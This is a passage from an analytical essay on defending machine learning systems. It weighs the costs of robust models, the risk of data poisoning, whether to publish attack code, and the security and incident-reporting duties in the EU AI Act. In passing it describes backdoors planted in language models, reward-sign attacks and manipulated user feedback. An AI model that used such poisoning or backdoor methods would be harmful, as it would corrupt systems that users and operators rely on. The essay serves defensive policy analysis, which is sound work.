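They compare the costs with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its predictions that somebody attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the two models cost the same when

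z = pkA / (1 − p + pk)

The robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than z. When k is 1, the formula reduces to z = pA. In their example, an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate (A) and 1 per cent of predictions are attacks (p), so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. The next table varies the assumptions for the same ordinary model.

| Predictions attacked | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
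|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |

Raff and colleagues judge the risk of poisoning close to zero for an average company. They argue that a company can check who labels its data and return to an older copy if necessary, and that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to try something else. They also looked for real attacks in a public catalogue and in well-known papers. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to fool a Chinese tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues' remedy is stronger identity checks, such as in-person registration, with no change to the model.

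Their estimate for poisoning is open to question. They found no poisoning by attackers without inside knowledge, but they had excluded manual attacks, including the one on Tay, so their search could have missed simple manipulation of user feedback. An attacker also may not need to change much data, since research on language models found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Finally, the calculation suits test-time attacks, which each affect one prediction, whereas a single training-time attack can affect every later decision the system makes.

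A stronger objection applies where lives are at stake, because the calculation counts only the company's own costs. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, for lucrative targets such as banks, and for successful companies whose models go into other companies' products, but they make no separate exception for severe harm to people. They say criminals have little to gain from attacking a hospital's model, because ransomware is a better use of their effort. That may be true, but it concerns only the likelihood of an attack and leaves open how badly one would harm patients.

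This objection doesn't show that hospitals should use robust models. If counting the harm to patients makes both attacks and ordinary errors 1,000 times worse, the acceptable loss of accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the two harms. If 0.01 per cent of predictions are attacked, a robust model that is one percentage point less accurate would misjudge about 100 more ordinary patients for each one it protected. The extra harm does justify spending more money, which the hospital and its supplier should put first into measures that don't reduce accuracy, such as testing each group separately and reviewing updates before release.

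Raff and colleagues are right about that order of priorities. They also recommend that experts regularly check a random sample of predictions, whether or not the company fears an attack. They expect that companies will eventually need robustness too, because attackers will target the model once ordinary security has closed the easier routes.

Rights are harder to include in a calculation that adds up errors as if they were interchangeable. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants, its accuracy is the same whether they are a random mix or all from one ethnic group. In the second case the lender may also be breaking discrimination law, and an attack that shifted its errors onto that group would not show up in its overall accuracy.

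### Whether to publish attacks

Li and colleagues link to their code in the abstract of the 2022 paper, but their brief remarks on "potential negative societal impacts" don't discuss whether releasing it was wise. The same phrase appears in the author checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2021, a year after it first required a statement on broader impact. Such rules make researchers consider misuse, but a few sentences can be enough to satisfy them.

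The main argument for publishing is that defenders can't test a defence against an attack they can't run. They also need enough detail to compare attacks. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers from their answers to queries. Only a few papers defined a threat model explicitly, and only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. The researchers argue that this slows the development of countermeasures. The 2022 code release provided useful detail of this kind, showing that the example runs share one random seed.

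The argument against publishing attack code is that attackers can use it immediately, while defenders need time. A company has to learn of the attack, work out whether it applies, and may have to retrain its model, which some companies will never do.

Publishing the reward attack probably helped researchers more than attackers. The attack can be as simple as reversing the sign of every reward, so attackers mainly lack access to someone's training system, which the published code doesn't provide. Releasing a ready-made malicious package would be harder to justify because it would also supply part of that access.

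Security researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell whoever can fix a flaw and publish later, commonly after 90 days. This works when somebody owns the vulnerable system. For example, the maintainers of image datasets could publish fingerprints of the images to protect against attackers who buy expired domains and change what they host. Nobody was in a similar position to fix the flaw described in the 2022 paper, because MAML is a published algorithm that anyone can use.

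Another approach is staged release. OpenAI was worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released increasingly large versions between February and November 2019. Researchers could likewise describe an attack first and release the code later. But staged release relies partly on watching for misuse between stages, and a well-hidden attack might go unnoticed.

### What official rules require

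The 2025 taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it. It gives developers and regulators common names for attacks, including poisoning and backdoors, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection or require anyone to report an attack.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system performs. Where appropriate, security measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data or pretrained components.

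A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya places these security duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Since the article covers both faults and attacks, a provider can't escape responsibility just because nobody knows which one made the system perform badly. According to the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), both requirements likewise call for resilience against disruptions to performance.

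Article 15 explicitly mentions only some of the six cases. It lists poisoned data and compromised pretrained components, but not attacks that alter rewards, data order or random numbers. The general duty in paragraph 5 probably covers these three as well, because the listed attacks are only a minimum.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers dishonest user feedback. Paragraph 5 applies to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who rates an answer has permission to do so. A regulator might reply that this permission doesn't extend to manipulating the system. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to control feedback loops, but only loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

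Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires information on performance for specific groups "when appropriate", but Article 15 doesn't require separate accuracy figures for each group.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and some of the examples come from the National Law Review.

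| System | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as employment, credit and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

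Emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses. But if a company first sold triage software to private hospitals in November 2027, it might never have to meet Article 15. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model unless the design changes significantly, and a supplier might argue that retraining on new data leaves the design unchanged.

The amendment also moves machinery to a group of products that the Act mostly doesn't regulate directly. Cars were already in this group, and the delivery robot probably belongs in it too. Separate product laws will add matching requirements "in due course".

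Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to SpringLex's unofficial copy, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system is reasonably likely to be linked to the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

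The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in any way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. This could matter in a suspected attack, because retraining the model might destroy the evidence.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's general start date in August 2026 unchanged, and the reporting duty in Article 73 follows that date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, so the duty seems to have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

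Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including cybersecurity and incident reporting. That article does not cover smaller language models, and many chatbots also fall outside the high-risk rules.

Article 73 requires providers to report harm, so a provider that discovers a backdoor before it has hurt anyone doesn't have to report it under this article. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the rules for devices cover other incidents.

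A missed emergency that seriously harmed a patient could count as an incident whether or not anyone had tampered with the software. But even if the supplier reported every case, the authorities would see about 220 reports a year instead of 200. To notice that the extra 20 came from one group, somebody would have to record each patient's group and compare the rates.
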